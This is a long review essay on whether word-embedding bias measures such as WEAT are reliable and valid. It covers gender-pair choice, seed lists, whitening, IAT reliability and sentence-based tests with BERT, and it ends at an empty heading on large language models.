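In the Google News vectors, "surgeon" leans male on an axis between "she" and "he" but female on an axis between "woman" and "man". In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) looked for such reversals by scoring 320 professions with ten gender pairs, one pair at a time, including "Mary"/"John" and "gal"/"guy".

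When the score was the difference between two cosines, as in WEAT, only about a quarter of the professions leaned towards the same gender with every pair. Agreement between the pairs on direction, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another changed a profession's score by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of the scores for about 48,000 common words.

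The form of a word also affected the scores. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Capitalizing "gal" and "guy" left almost no agreement with the lower-case pair (0.03), probably because "Guy" is also a man's name. Capitalizing "she" and "he" left an agreement of 0.65.

Zhang and colleagues then tried 26 animal names that specify a sex, such as "lioness" and "rooster". With "she" and "he", agreement with the correct sex was 0.54, so the scores were right for 20 of the 26 names. Some errors are understandable, since "lion" and "dog" can refer to animals of either sex. For 58 stereotypically masculine or feminine traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", agreement was 0.35 with "she" and "he" but only 0.07 with "woman" and "man".

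The ten pairs define related but distinct axes. The cosine between two of them averaged 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, whereas cosines between axes defined by randomly chosen words average zero. A word far from the middle of one axis will usually fall on the same side of another, though one near the middle can easily fall on the opposite side.

The problem for WEAT is smaller than these reversals suggest. If a new gender pair shifts every profession's score toward male by the same small amount, many professions near zero will switch from female to male, but WEAT's effect size will not change. The original tests also averaged over eight male and eight female words instead of relying on one pair.

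### Different lists for the same concept

Scores can vary even between whole word lists meant to represent the same group. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers. They imagined a researcher asking whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romances but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography, so the researcher would find a clear difference between the genres with some lists and none with others.

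This variation arises partly because the lists do not all represent the same concept. One contains words such as "she" and "her", while another contains "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which describe jobs and roles that people associate with women. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the analysis without the original code and again found large differences between lists of female words.

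Lists can also overlap too much to be useful. Antoniak and Mimno built an axis from each pair of lists and measured how far apart it placed them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for careers and family scored 0.93, but common surnames of Black and white Americans scored only 0.05, partly because both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson". In Wikipedia text, Antoniak and Mimno also found that a single axis captured the difference between two lists less well when the lists were more similar (a correlation of −0.67 for artificially generated lists). Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but it almost disappeared or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

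WEAT's p-value does not reflect these problems, because the permutation test only reshuffles words already on the lists. A researcher could pick words to get a desired result, as Ethayarajh and colleagues showed with "door" and "curtain". Caliskan and colleagues had less room to do this because they took their lists from earlier psychological studies, although they still chose which studies to use.

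### Repeating the measurement

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested three kinds of reliability in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on Wikipedia articles and on posts from two Reddit forums, one on science and one on history. They trained 32 sets of vectors for each combination of text and algorithm, and scored words with 23 gender pairs.

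| Kind of reliability | What changes | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random starting point of training | Mostly above 0.6 |
| Consistency across measures | The formula for the score | Mostly low |
| Internal consistency | The words within a list, or the gender pairs | Mostly 0.7 or higher |

Du and colleagues measured test-retest reliability with an intraclass correlation. For a single word, this is roughly the share of the variation in its scores that comes from differences between gender pairs, with the rest coming from the training runs. Most words had values above 0.6, so retraining the model usually changes a word's score less than choosing another gender pair does.

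Rare words were less reliable. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 of the most common words had a value below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 across the full vocabulary. Researchers can reduce this source of error by averaging scores across several training runs.

Internal consistency concerns whether the items that a researcher averages behave alike. Du and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, n, and the average correlation between them, r. If the items vary equally,

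alpha = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 23 gender pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7, the usual threshold for an acceptable measure. With eight items, the required correlation is 0.23. The average over many pairs can therefore rank words consistently even if any two pairs agree poorly. This reconciles the result with the frequent reversals that Zhang and colleagues found, and it is the main argument for using long lists.

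The researchers also calculated alpha for six of the original target lists, such as mathematics, science and family. Here a high value means the scores of a list's eight words rise and fall together as the gender pair changes. It does not show that all eight lean towards the same gender, because alpha ignores constant differences between words. The results also depended on the text, with the mathematics list consistent in the science forum but much less so in the history forum, where people may use words such as "equation" and "addition" rarely or in other senses.

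Du and colleagues compared three formulas to test whether their scores were consistent. The first takes the difference between two cosines. The second, RIPA, projects the target word's vector, at its full length, onto the axis between two gender words. The third, the neighbourhood measure, counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female. Intraclass correlations between the formulas were mostly low, and Du and colleagues concluded that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender.

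That conclusion is probably too strong. Target words' scores under any two formulas correlated between 0.84 and 0.92, so the formulas largely agree on which words are more male. The intraclass correlation for a word compares how its score changes from one gender pair to the next, and it can also be low because two formulas spread the scores differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine difference and RIPA nearly always agreed on a profession's direction (0.83), but their agreement with the neighbourhood measure was only moderate (about 0.5). The choice of gender words mattered more than the choice between the two projection formulas.

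### Comparing the size of scores

Two scores of the same size do not always mean the same thing. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, prove that the highest association score a word can have depends on the attribute words. With one attribute word on each side, at an angle θ to each other, the maximum is

2 × sin(θ/2) = √(2 − 2 × cos θ)

In the Google News embeddings, the cosine is 0.61 between "she" and "he" and 0.77 between "woman" and "man". The maximum possible score is therefore 0.88 for the first pair and 0.68 for the second, so a word equally aligned with both axes scores 30% higher with "she" and "he". Some of the changes in size that Zhang and colleagues found must come from this difference, which researchers can remove by dividing each score by the maximum for its word pair.

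WEAT's effect size has the same maximum whichever attribute words a researcher uses. An effect size near zero means only that the two target lists have similar average associations with the attribute words, and individual words may still have strong associations. For example, if one target list contains "engineer" and "nurse" and the other contains "pilot" and "secretary", the two averages could be equal even though all four jobs have strong gender associations.

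Schröder and colleagues also give a less convincing example from the language model BERT. They compared "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist", which gave an effect size of 1.73. When they replaced "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more stereotyped, the effect size fell to −0.09. But the effect size for four words cannot be less than 1 if both male jobs score as more male than both female ones. The published figures are possible only if "nurse" scored as more male than "footballer" and "bishop", and in that case the effect size should have fallen.

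The number of dimensions in the vectors also affects scores. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. They measured "direct bias", the average absolute cosine between profession words and a gender axis. It fell towards zero as the number of dimensions grew, and it varied more with the number of dimensions than with the choice of text. Whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored higher also depended on the number of dimensions.

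The likely cause is that random vectors tend to be closer to right angles when they contain more numbers. For random vectors of n numbers, the average size of the cosine is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.080 for 100 numbers and 0.046 for 300. An earlier team reported a direct bias of 0.08 for professions in the Google News vectors, which have 300 numbers. That is less than twice the random average of 0.046, so it is weaker evidence of bias than a comparison with zero would suggest.

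WEAT is less vulnerable because its effect size stays the same if longer vectors shrink every score by the same proportion. Mirzaev and colleagues also found that the order of the professions was fairly steady once vectors had at least 128 numbers. Most of the vectors in the main association studies have 300. Comparisons between texts need more caution. When the researchers resampled the word lists, the difference in direct bias between the politics and pictures forums on Reddit could easily have been due to chance (p > 0.5), while the difference between programming and politics was clear (p < 0.001).

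### Anisotropy and whitening

Cosine similarity is easiest to interpret when vectors spread evenly in all directions. In many embeddings, they crowd into a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Even unrelated words then have high cosines, and the crowded directions can hide smaller differences in meaning.

Whitening is a way to correct this. It subtracts the average vector from every vector, then shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary most and stretches those in which they vary least. If μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary, each vector x becomes

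z = Σ^(−1/2) × (x − μ)

Suppose each vector contains two numbers, both with an average of zero and with standard deviations of 4 and 1 respectively. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88, because the first number dominates. Dividing each number by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of zero.

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the ten original WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. Two were static embeddings, GloVe and word2vec. Three were the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which produce contextual embeddings, so the researchers averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. The other two were versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further to spread out their vectors.

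Of the 70 results, 22 (31%) changed significance, with 12 losing it and 10 gaining it. Some of these changes were small, such as a fall in effect size from 0.50 to 0.32 that moved the p-value from 0.02 to 0.10. Others were large, including one in GPT-2, where the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors was 0.997, so nearly all of them pointed the same way. Before whitening, weapons were closer to pleasant words than instruments were (effect size −0.87). Afterwards, instruments were closer, as expected (1.05).

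Whitening probably corrected an error in that case. It also raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word relatedness from 0.26 to 0.62.

The original claims were based on static embeddings, which are much less anisotropic. The average cosine was 0.19 in GloVe and 0.06 in word2vec. The table shows both models' effect sizes for the eight tests that have human IAT results, with an asterisk marking results that were not significant.

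| Test | GloVe, before | GloVe, after | word2vec, before | word2vec, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Instruments/weapons | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| European American/African American names | 0.95 | 0.24* | 0.67 | 0.22* |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics/arts | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09* |
| Science/arts | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59* |
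| Mental/physical disease | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Young/old people's names | 0.75* | 0.39* | 0.72* | 0.33* |

Only one GloVe result and three word2vec results changed significance, and all four lost it. Effect sizes moved in both directions across the seven models, but 19 of the 20 static effect sizes fell across all ten tests.

The race association weakened but did not disappear. The two tests with names from the résumé experiment remained significant, with effect sizes of about 0.8, down from 1.3. These tests probably count as one result, because their effect sizes match each other in both static models, before and after whitening, even though the tests are supposed to use different pleasant and unpleasant words. Ono and colleagues could not explain why the race results fell so much. Whitening may have weakened the information about word frequency that vectors also encode, but the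 researchers did not test this.

Whitening also may not always improve the results. It raised GloVe's correlation with human ratings of word pairs on two tests, from 0.48 to 0.59 and from 0.30 to 0.38. For word2vec, one correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 and the other rose from 0.44 to 0.47. It is therefore unclear whether the loss of word2vec's mathematics and science results is a correction, especially as whitening hardly changed the mathematics result in GloVe. Ono and colleagues estimated the whitening from a single collection of Wikipedia articles and did not test how much the results depend on that choice.

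Their GloVe vectors contain 100 numbers and were trained on six billion words, whereas Caliskan and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers trained on 840 billion words, so the experiment cannot show how whitening would affect the original GloVe results. The unwhitened word2vec results are easier to compare because both teams used the Google News vectors. Four of the eight effect sizes match to two decimal places, but the age result is 0.72, whereas Caliskan and colleagues reported −0.08. The teams may have handled missing or capitalized names differently, which can change the result a great deal when each list has only eight names.

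### Longer lists and repeated results

The best reply to these criticisms is that the main tests average over many words and that several of their results recur. But longer lists do not solve every problem. Bhatia and Walasek's lists of thousands of rated words predicted IAT results only somewhat better than the original 50 words did. Antoniak and Mimno note that Kozlowski and colleagues gained little by adding word pairs to their axes. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual words but not errors that a whole list shares, such as those caused by rare names.

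The most stable associations are those of flowers and musical instruments with pleasant words, and of men's names with careers. They appear in GloVe and word2vec vectors and in vectors trained on web text, news and encyclopedia articles, and they remain large after whitening. The disease result is equally stable, although the ordinary meanings of the test words may explain it.

Researchers can also check how well an embedding represents pleasantness before they use it to study anything else. Toney and Caliskan (2021) developed such a check in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*. It estimates the valence of words from their vectors and compares the estimates with human ratings. Toney and Caliskan applied it to static embeddings in seven languages, including Chinese, Polish and Turkish, and to English text from the past 200 years. The estimates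 were consistently accurate for words that do not refer to social groups, and they conclude that these associations are widely shared across languages and centuries.

This supports the flower and instrument results, since those tests also concern the valence of ordinary things. It supports the race and age results less, because an embedding could represent the pleasantness of common nouns accurately and still have poor vectors for rare names. The race results have the same direction in every static embedding here, but their size and significance depend on the names, the algorithm and whitening. The age result is the least dependable of the eight, since tests on the same Google News vectors have given conflicting results. The mathematics and science results are stable in GloVe but depend on the geometry in word2vec.

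Scores for individual words need the most caution. Making "surgeon" plural can reverse its gender association, so a single occupation's score is weak evidence of what people associate with that job unless the score is large and holds for several gender pairs.

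## Do the scores measure the same thing as human associations?

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept, and psychologists judge it from several kinds of evidence. For word vectors, the main evidence is agreement with the IAT, so the IAT's own validity matters too.

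### How good is the human yardstick?

The IAT often gives the same person different scores on different days. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings at about 0.50. Scores from different parts of a single sitting are more consistent (about 0.80), so something must also change between sittings, such as a person's mood or recent experience.

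This instability limits how strongly IAT scores can correlate with anything else. If half of the variation in scores is random error, the highest expected correlation with another measure is √0.50, or about 0.71, even if that measure tracks the underlying association perfectly.

Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts the outcomes it should predict. For the IAT, the outcome is usually behaviour, such as how far someone sits from an African American person or whether a Swedish recruiter discriminates against obese applicants. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. When they used IAT scores and self-reports together to predict behaviour, the standardized coefficients were 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for self-reports.

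Both effects are small, but they vary widely with the method. The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour averaged 0.37 in 13 studies with several favourable features, such as a standard IAT and a close match between the attitude and the behaviour. In six studies that scored low on these features, it averaged 0.02. Some researchers had compared attitudes with only remotely related behaviour, such as racial attitudes with tobacco use.

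Most of the studies were also too small. A study needs about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, but the reports averaged 166. The psychology blog Replication Index similarly complains that millions of people have taken an IAT, but far fewer have taken part in studies that also measured behaviour.

If the IAT captures automatic reactions, it should predict behaviour that people cannot easily control, such as body language, better than it predicts deliberate choices. Kurdi and colleagues found no such difference in their meta-analysis.

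Psychologists also disagree about whether the test measures personal attitudes or knowledge of the culture. Someone who is fond of old people but knows that advertisers prize youth might still pair "young" with "pleasant" quickly. In 2004, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to exclude such knowledge by replacing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". White participants showed less racial prejudice on this version, and their scores matched their self-reports more closely. Critics replied that the new labels simply encourage people to report their opinions.

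If the IAT partly measures cultural knowledge, that is a bigger problem for diagnosing prejudice than for comparing people's associations with text. Text contains whatever a culture repeats, including views that many readers reject, so the IAT's agreement with word vectors would be easier to explain. But that agreement would also be weaker evidence of what people privately feel.

### Individuals and crowds

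In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg ask why a person's IAT score can change considerably within weeks while the average for a state or country hardly moves. They also ask why individual scores predict behaviour weakly when regional averages can correlate strongly with inequality in the region. As an example, Durrheim and colleagues cite US police, who were more likely to use disproportionate lethal force in regions where residents had higher average implicit prejudice.

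Payne and his co-authors conclude that implicit bias is more a property of situations than of people. In their account, an IAT score reflects the associations that come to mind most easily at the time of the test, which depend heavily on a person's surroundings. Individual scores fluctuate because people's immediate surroundings change from day to day. The conditions a whole region shares, such as who lives where and who holds which jobs, change slowly.

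Averages would also be stable if implicit bias were an ordinary personal trait that the IAT measures badly, as Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020. Random errors largely cancel out when researchers average many scores. The reliability of a regional average is

reliability = B / (B + W/n)

where B is the variance of the true averages across regions, W is the variance of scores within a region, and n is the number of people tested in each. Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, about the same as the country averages in Lewis and Lupyan's study, and the scores within each region have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 50 people per region, the reliability is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0032), or 0.22. With 1,000 people, it is 0.85. The calculation is the same whether the associations belong to people or to situations, so stable averages cannot decide between the two views.

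Both views support comparing vectors with population averages instead of individual scores. An embedding already combines text from many writers, and Durrheim and colleagues value it for measuring bias directly in a community's language. If Payne and colleagues are right, the comparison makes even more sense, because the text people read is part of their surroundings.

Averaging removes only random error. Some psychologists argue that people simplify the IAT by grouping whatever stands out, and both unpleasant words and unfamiliar names stand out. If so, people would quickly pair unfamiliar names with unpleasant words even if they disliked no one. Word vectors also tend to place rare names near unpleasant words. The two tests could therefore give the same result for a group because its names are unfamiliar, and testing more people or using more text would not correct the error.

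Measuring individuals from their writing is less well established. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, analysed posts by 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app. They placed each user's words on axes such as commitment, which ran from "quit" and "give up" to "persist". Scores for goal-setting and belief in one's own abilities were associated with how long users exercised afterwards. Deng and Li interpret a score as a sign of what a person's language expresses, not as a direct observation of their state of mind.

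### Stereotypes and valence

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure excludes things it is not meant to measure. An attitude is a general evaluation of a group as good or bad, whereas a stereotype is a belief that its members have a particular trait. A test of whether people associate a group with intelligence should therefore measure more than whether they like the group.

The IAT can fail this requirement. *Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji, 2017) describes a conflict between a stereotype and an attitude. A common American stereotype portrays Black people as athletic, but white Americans who took an IAT associated "athletic" with white people and "wimpy" with Black people. They seem to have matched the positive trait to their own group regardless of the stereotype.

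Using two positive traits should reduce the problem. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024) did this and still found a small but significant relationship between implicit attitudes and implicit stereotypes (partial η² = 0.04). Self-reports may have a similar weakness. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* (2017) suggests that people's ratings of a group's competence, morality and sociability share one overall evaluation.

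Durrheim and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Benedek Kurdi and others in which social groups that scored higher on warmth also tended to score higher on competence, both in word vectors and in IAT results. The study measured the positions of 20 social categories, such as professionals, unemployed people, Muslims and Christians, in vectors trained on 600 billion words of online text. The results differ from a prominent theory of stereotypes, according to which people's views of a group's warmth and competence are unrelated or even opposed, as when they consider a group capable but cold.

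Durrheim and colleagues take this as a sign that vectors capture implicit associations. The vectors and the IAT do agree, but possibly only about valence. "Friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, and "unfriendly" and "dumb" are insults, so axes built from these words could both mainly measure how favourably people write about a group.

Researchers can check by removing valence from the score. Let p be a word's position on the competence axis, q its position on the valence axis, and r the cosine between the two axes. The part of the competence score that is unrelated to valence is

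(p − r × q) / √(1 − r²)

With invented values of 0.30 for p, 0.40 for q and 0.6 for r, this gives 0.06/0.8, or 0.075. Three quarters of the apparent association with competence would then have come from pleasantness.

The gender results are less vulnerable to this problem. Careers and family are both broadly positive, and in GloVe a word's pleasantness was almost unrelated to its gender association. The tests of race and age use pleasant and unpleasant words by design, so they can reveal a general evaluation but not a specific stereotype.

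### Topic and style

Vectors also reflect what texts are about and how people write them. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) criticises researchers for calculating a geometric quantity, usually cosine similarity, and naming it after a social concept without enough validation. It cites work by Caliskan and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues as examples.

Their argument divides each vector into a part c, which represents the intended concept, and a part z, which represents everything else. The cosine between two vectors is then

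cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / [√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²)]

Suppose c has a length of 1 and z a length of 3 in both vectors, and the two z parts are identical because the words belong to the same topic. If the c parts are also identical, the cosine is 10/10, or 1. If the c parts are exact opposites, the cosine is 8/10, or 0.8, so reversing the concept lowers it by only 0.2.

WEAT partly avoids this problem because it subtracts one average cosine from another, which cancels the effect of any topic that a target word shares equally with both attribute lists. A topic shared with only one list still affects the score. The unpleasant words from the 1998 experiment include "murder", "kill" and "assault", which often appear in the same texts as the names of weapons. The result for instruments and weapons could therefore partly reflect the topic of violence. A simple way to check is to repeat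 the test using only unpleasant words such as "filth", "stink" and "vomit". But people presumably dislike weapons largely because of violence, so it may be impossible to separate topic from attitude.

Li and colleagues also give a proof that an algorithm without labels cannot isolate a social concept. Let h contain the concept and all the other factors behind a text, and assume that these factors are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If R is a rotation and G is the process that turns the factors into text, then

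h′ = Rh and G′(h′) = G(RᵀRh) = G(h)

The rotated factors have the same distribution as the originals and produce the same text. An algorithm therefore cannot determine from the text alone which version is correct, and any dimension it learns may mix the concept with topic, style or authorship.

The difficulty of interpreting unlabelled embedding dimensions is less serious for WEAT because researchers supply the labels by choosing attribute words, and rotating the embedding space leaves every cosine unchanged. The greater risk is that the chosen words also share a topic other than the attribute they are meant to represent.

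Li and colleagues propose that researchers report a standard set of validity checks:

- whether the measure is stable when repeated
- whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity)
- whether it separates cases whose answer is already known
- whether it predicts relevant outcomes
- whether it is distinct from topic, style and similar influences
- whether it adds anything to simpler measures (incremental validity)

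They also suggest having a language model rewrite each text so that it keeps its topic but loses the opinion or other quality of interest. Subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's should remove much of the effect of topic. This method is better suited to scoring whole documents than to WEAT, which scores single words. To apply it to WEAT, researchers would have to rewrite the corpus and retrain the vectors.

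WEAT gives the expected results on known cases, such as flowers and insects, and has some convergent validity because its results usually match the direction of IAT results. Its incremental validity is more doubtful because simple PMI scores predicted the gender makeup of occupations almost as well as word vectors did.

### Implicit and explicit bias in the same text

Greenwald, who helped create the IAT, has also questioned whether WEAT is the text equivalent of the IAT. In *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) argue that a WEAT score mixes explicit and implicit bias and so measures neither properly. Their argument complicates the finding that word vectors match average implicit attitudes better than explicit ones.

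They tried to separate explicit from implicit bias by sorting sentences. A sentence that names a category and contains a pleasant or unpleasant word, such as "Flower is not beautiful", counted as evidence of explicit bias. One that instead names a member of the category, such as "Rose is beautiful", counted as evidence of implicit bias. A program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and they compared the averages for the two categories. Unlike WEAT, this method can classify "not beautiful" as negative. They applied it to English and Chinese Wikipedia, Twitter and the Chinese social network Weibo.

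In English Wikipedia, sentences with labels for African Americans were more positive than those with labels for European Americans, but sentences with first names typical of each group showed the opposite. Labels and names also gave conflicting results on Twitter. In the Chinese texts, they conflicted for China and America but not for the two American groups.

The contrast between group labels and names probably does not separate explicit from implicit bias, because writing "Rose is beautiful" is as deliberate as writing "Flower is beautiful". Sentences with first names describe individuals, while those with group labels often concern history, politics or discrimination, so a difference in topic could also explain the result. The study does show that names and group labels can give opposite results, which matters because the original race test used only names.

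### Association and belief

A static embedding does not record how two things are related. "Doctors cure disease" and "doctors cause disease" both put "doctors" near "disease", though the verbs affect the embedding slightly differently. Durrheim and colleagues ask whether "first lady" might get a masculine score simply because it often appears near "president". The fitness scores have a similar weakness because they average the vectors of a user's words. A post that says "I will never quit" contains "quit", one of the words that stand for low commitment.

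Some psychologists hold that human attitudes consist of propositions, statements that specify how things are related and can be true or false. On this view, an association score leaves out an essential part of an attitude. Bao extends the argument to language in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)* (2024). "I am happy" and "I want to be happy" both link "I" with "happy", but only the first means that the speaker is happy.

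Bao's test uses BERT models, which learn by predicting missing words in sentences. For example, it gives a model "I ___ rose" and compares the probabilities of "like" and "dislike":

score = log P(like | sentence) − log P(dislike | sentence)

Taking the difference between the average scores for 25 flowers and 25 insects cancels any general tendency of the model to prefer "like". Bao repeated the comparison with "notice" and "ignore", and with "Most people" instead of "I". The table shows the effect sizes for 12 BERT models together. A positive value means the first category is more liked or noticed.

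| Comparison | Like/dislike, "I" | Like/dislike, "Most people" | Notice/ignore, "I" | Notice/ignore, "Most people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Instruments/weapons | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| European American/African American names | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.54 | −0.65 |
| Young/old people's names | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.62 | 0.05 |

The results for liking are in the same direction as the IAT's, but the effects are much smaller than WEAT's. The results for noticing are mostly different, and for race they are reversed. Bao argues that "notice" and "ignore" also differ in valence, so a model containing only associations with pleasantness should have given similar results for both pairs of verbs. Bao concludes that language stores meaning as propositions rather than as mere co-occurrences.

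The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that BERT distinguishes liking from noticing. A model based purely on co-occurrence could too, because "like" and "notice" appear near different words. A WEAT with the same four verbs as attribute words would be a useful comparison. A stricter test would keep the words the same and change only the relation between them, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

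Another of Bao's results fits the propositional view less well. BERT linked men with mathematics and women with the arts about equally strongly whether the sentence said that people "are interested in" a subject (0.48) or "are good at" it (0.39). The two sentences express different beliefs, but their scores did not differ significantly, and the result for science was similar. Writers may hold both stereotypes equally, or the models may respond mostly to the association between gender and subject.

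Using complete sentences did not always improve predictions. Bao's sentence-based scores correlated at 0.74 with the percentage of men in each of 50 occupations, significantly less than the 0.89 for GloVe's association scores. Across 3,644 first names, however, adding Bao's scores to a regression on GloVe's raised the explained variation in a transformed measure of how male each name is from 63.5% to 77.6%.

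A single BERT model is also unreliable. The agreement between individual models ranged from 0.14 to 0.69 across Bao's 15 studies, and for occupations it was 0.28. Averaging 12 models raises this to

12 × 0.28 / (1 + 11 × 0.28) = 0.82

The average is dependable, but the result from any one model may not be.

A test of BERT cannot show whether people's implicit associations are propositions, and experiments with people give conflicting evidence. In the experiment by Kurdi, Morris and Cushman, implicit evaluations reflected information about causes. In those by Hauser and Schwarz, they reflected which words usually appear with a verb. People may well use both kinds of information, but static vectors contain mainly the second.

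### How much of the mind do the tests cover?

Content validity is how fully a measure covers the concept it is meant to represent. The eight original tests with IAT results cover only a few contrasts, each between two categories. They can show that flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words, but not whether the vectors match people's judgment that a rose is more like a tulip than like a tree. Researchers need to compare many more words to support the claim that models organize concepts as people do.

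Free association offers a way to do this. A participant sees a cue such as "salty" and gives the first word that comes to mind, perhaps "sweet". With thousands of cues, researchers can map a network of associations and find clusters of closely linked words. Swift (2020), in *Word Embeddings Inherently Recover the Conceptual Organization of the Human Mind*, compared such clusters in English, Dutch and Japanese with clusters of the same words in embeddings trained on web text. If A is the set of human clusters and E the set of embedding clusters, the agreement between them is

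agreement = 2 × [H(A) − H(A|E)] / [H(A) + H(E)]

H(A) is the uncertainty about which human cluster a word belongs to, and H(A|E) is the uncertainty that remains once the word's embedding cluster is known. Agreement ranged from 76% in Japanese to 79% in English, and was around 90% when only the strongest human associations were used.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the formula does not correct for chance. If someone twice divides 7,000 words at random into 1,400 clusters of five, two words that share a cluster the first time will almost never share one the second time. The formula still gives an agreement of 78%, because H(A) and H(E) are both log 1,400, or 7.24, and H(A|E) is about log 5, or 1.61. The English network contained about 7,000 words, so an agreement of 79% is good evidence only if the real clusters were considerably larger than five words. Choosing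 stronger associations probably makes the clusters smaller, which would raise the agreement expected by chance.

Swift also measured whether the clusters had similar meanings and found matches for 81% of them in Dutch and 99% in Japanese. This measure is partly circular because it uses the embedding's own vectors to represent the meaning of the human clusters. The Japanese network also had only 717 words. The study therefore supports the claim that vectors group many related words much as people do, but it doesn't show that they reproduce the organization of the mind.

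*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to 5,877 cue words from about 22,000 participants. The study turned these responses into vectors, then compared both these and two sets of vectors trained on text with independent human judgements. The text-based vectors came from fastText and BGE-M3, a newer multilingual model. The first row of the table shows the average correlation with people's judgements of how related two words are, across six data sets. The second row shows the average share of variation explained in ratings of single words for qualities such as valence and concreteness.

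| Human judgement | Free associations | fastText | BGE-M3 | Free associations and fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of word pairs (r) | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.52 | not reported |
| Ratings of single words (R²) | 0.60 | 0.67 | not reported | 0.72 |

Free associations did much better than text on word pairs. The comparison favours them somewhat, because both tasks ask people directly about single words, and two of the six data sets cover only animals. The researchers also gave BGE-M3 each word in isolation, although the model normally processes words in context.

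The fastText vectors, which are learned from text, predicted people's ratings of single words better than free associations did, mostly because of their advantage on a few qualities, including concreteness and the age at which people learn a word. Combining the two sources predicted the ratings better than using either alone, even for words that the researchers had left out of the fitting. People's associations and the fastText vectors therefore each contain information that the other lacks.

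### The case for validity

Durrheim and colleagues conclude from their review that embeddings give "robust, reproducible and valid estimates of social biases". As evidence of reproducibility, they cite studies in which researchers trained vectors many times on samples of the same text. In one, "boyish" was masculine in all 25 sets of vectors and always less masculine than "tough guy". This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a particular training run, but not that another word list would give the same result.

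The evidence cited for validity includes two studies in which embeddings and human coders largely agreed about the topics of texts, with agreement between 87% and 95% in one of them. This shows that embeddings capture what texts are about, but not that they capture attitudes. Another cited result is the close match between Google News vectors and people's ratings on race, but the match was much weaker for the three other sets of vectors in the same study.

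Their account of the employment results contains two errors. They give the relationship between gender associations and women's share of occupations once as r = 0.50 and once as r² = 0.50. The r² figure is correct, so the correlation is about 0.71. They also report that changes in women's employment over the twentieth century predicted the vectors' gender associations (r² = 0.24). That regression used each occupation's employment share in each decade, not the change between decades, so lasting differences between occupations could account for most of the result.

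The review barely covers discriminant validity, where the evidence is weakest. The case is strongest for gender. Vectors from four collections of text agree closely with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine words are, and these associations do not merely reflect valence. For race and class, agreement with people's ratings is weaker and depends more on the text. Researchers have also done less to rule out valence, topic and the rarity of names as explanations for the results on social groups.

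## Do large language models keep the same associations?

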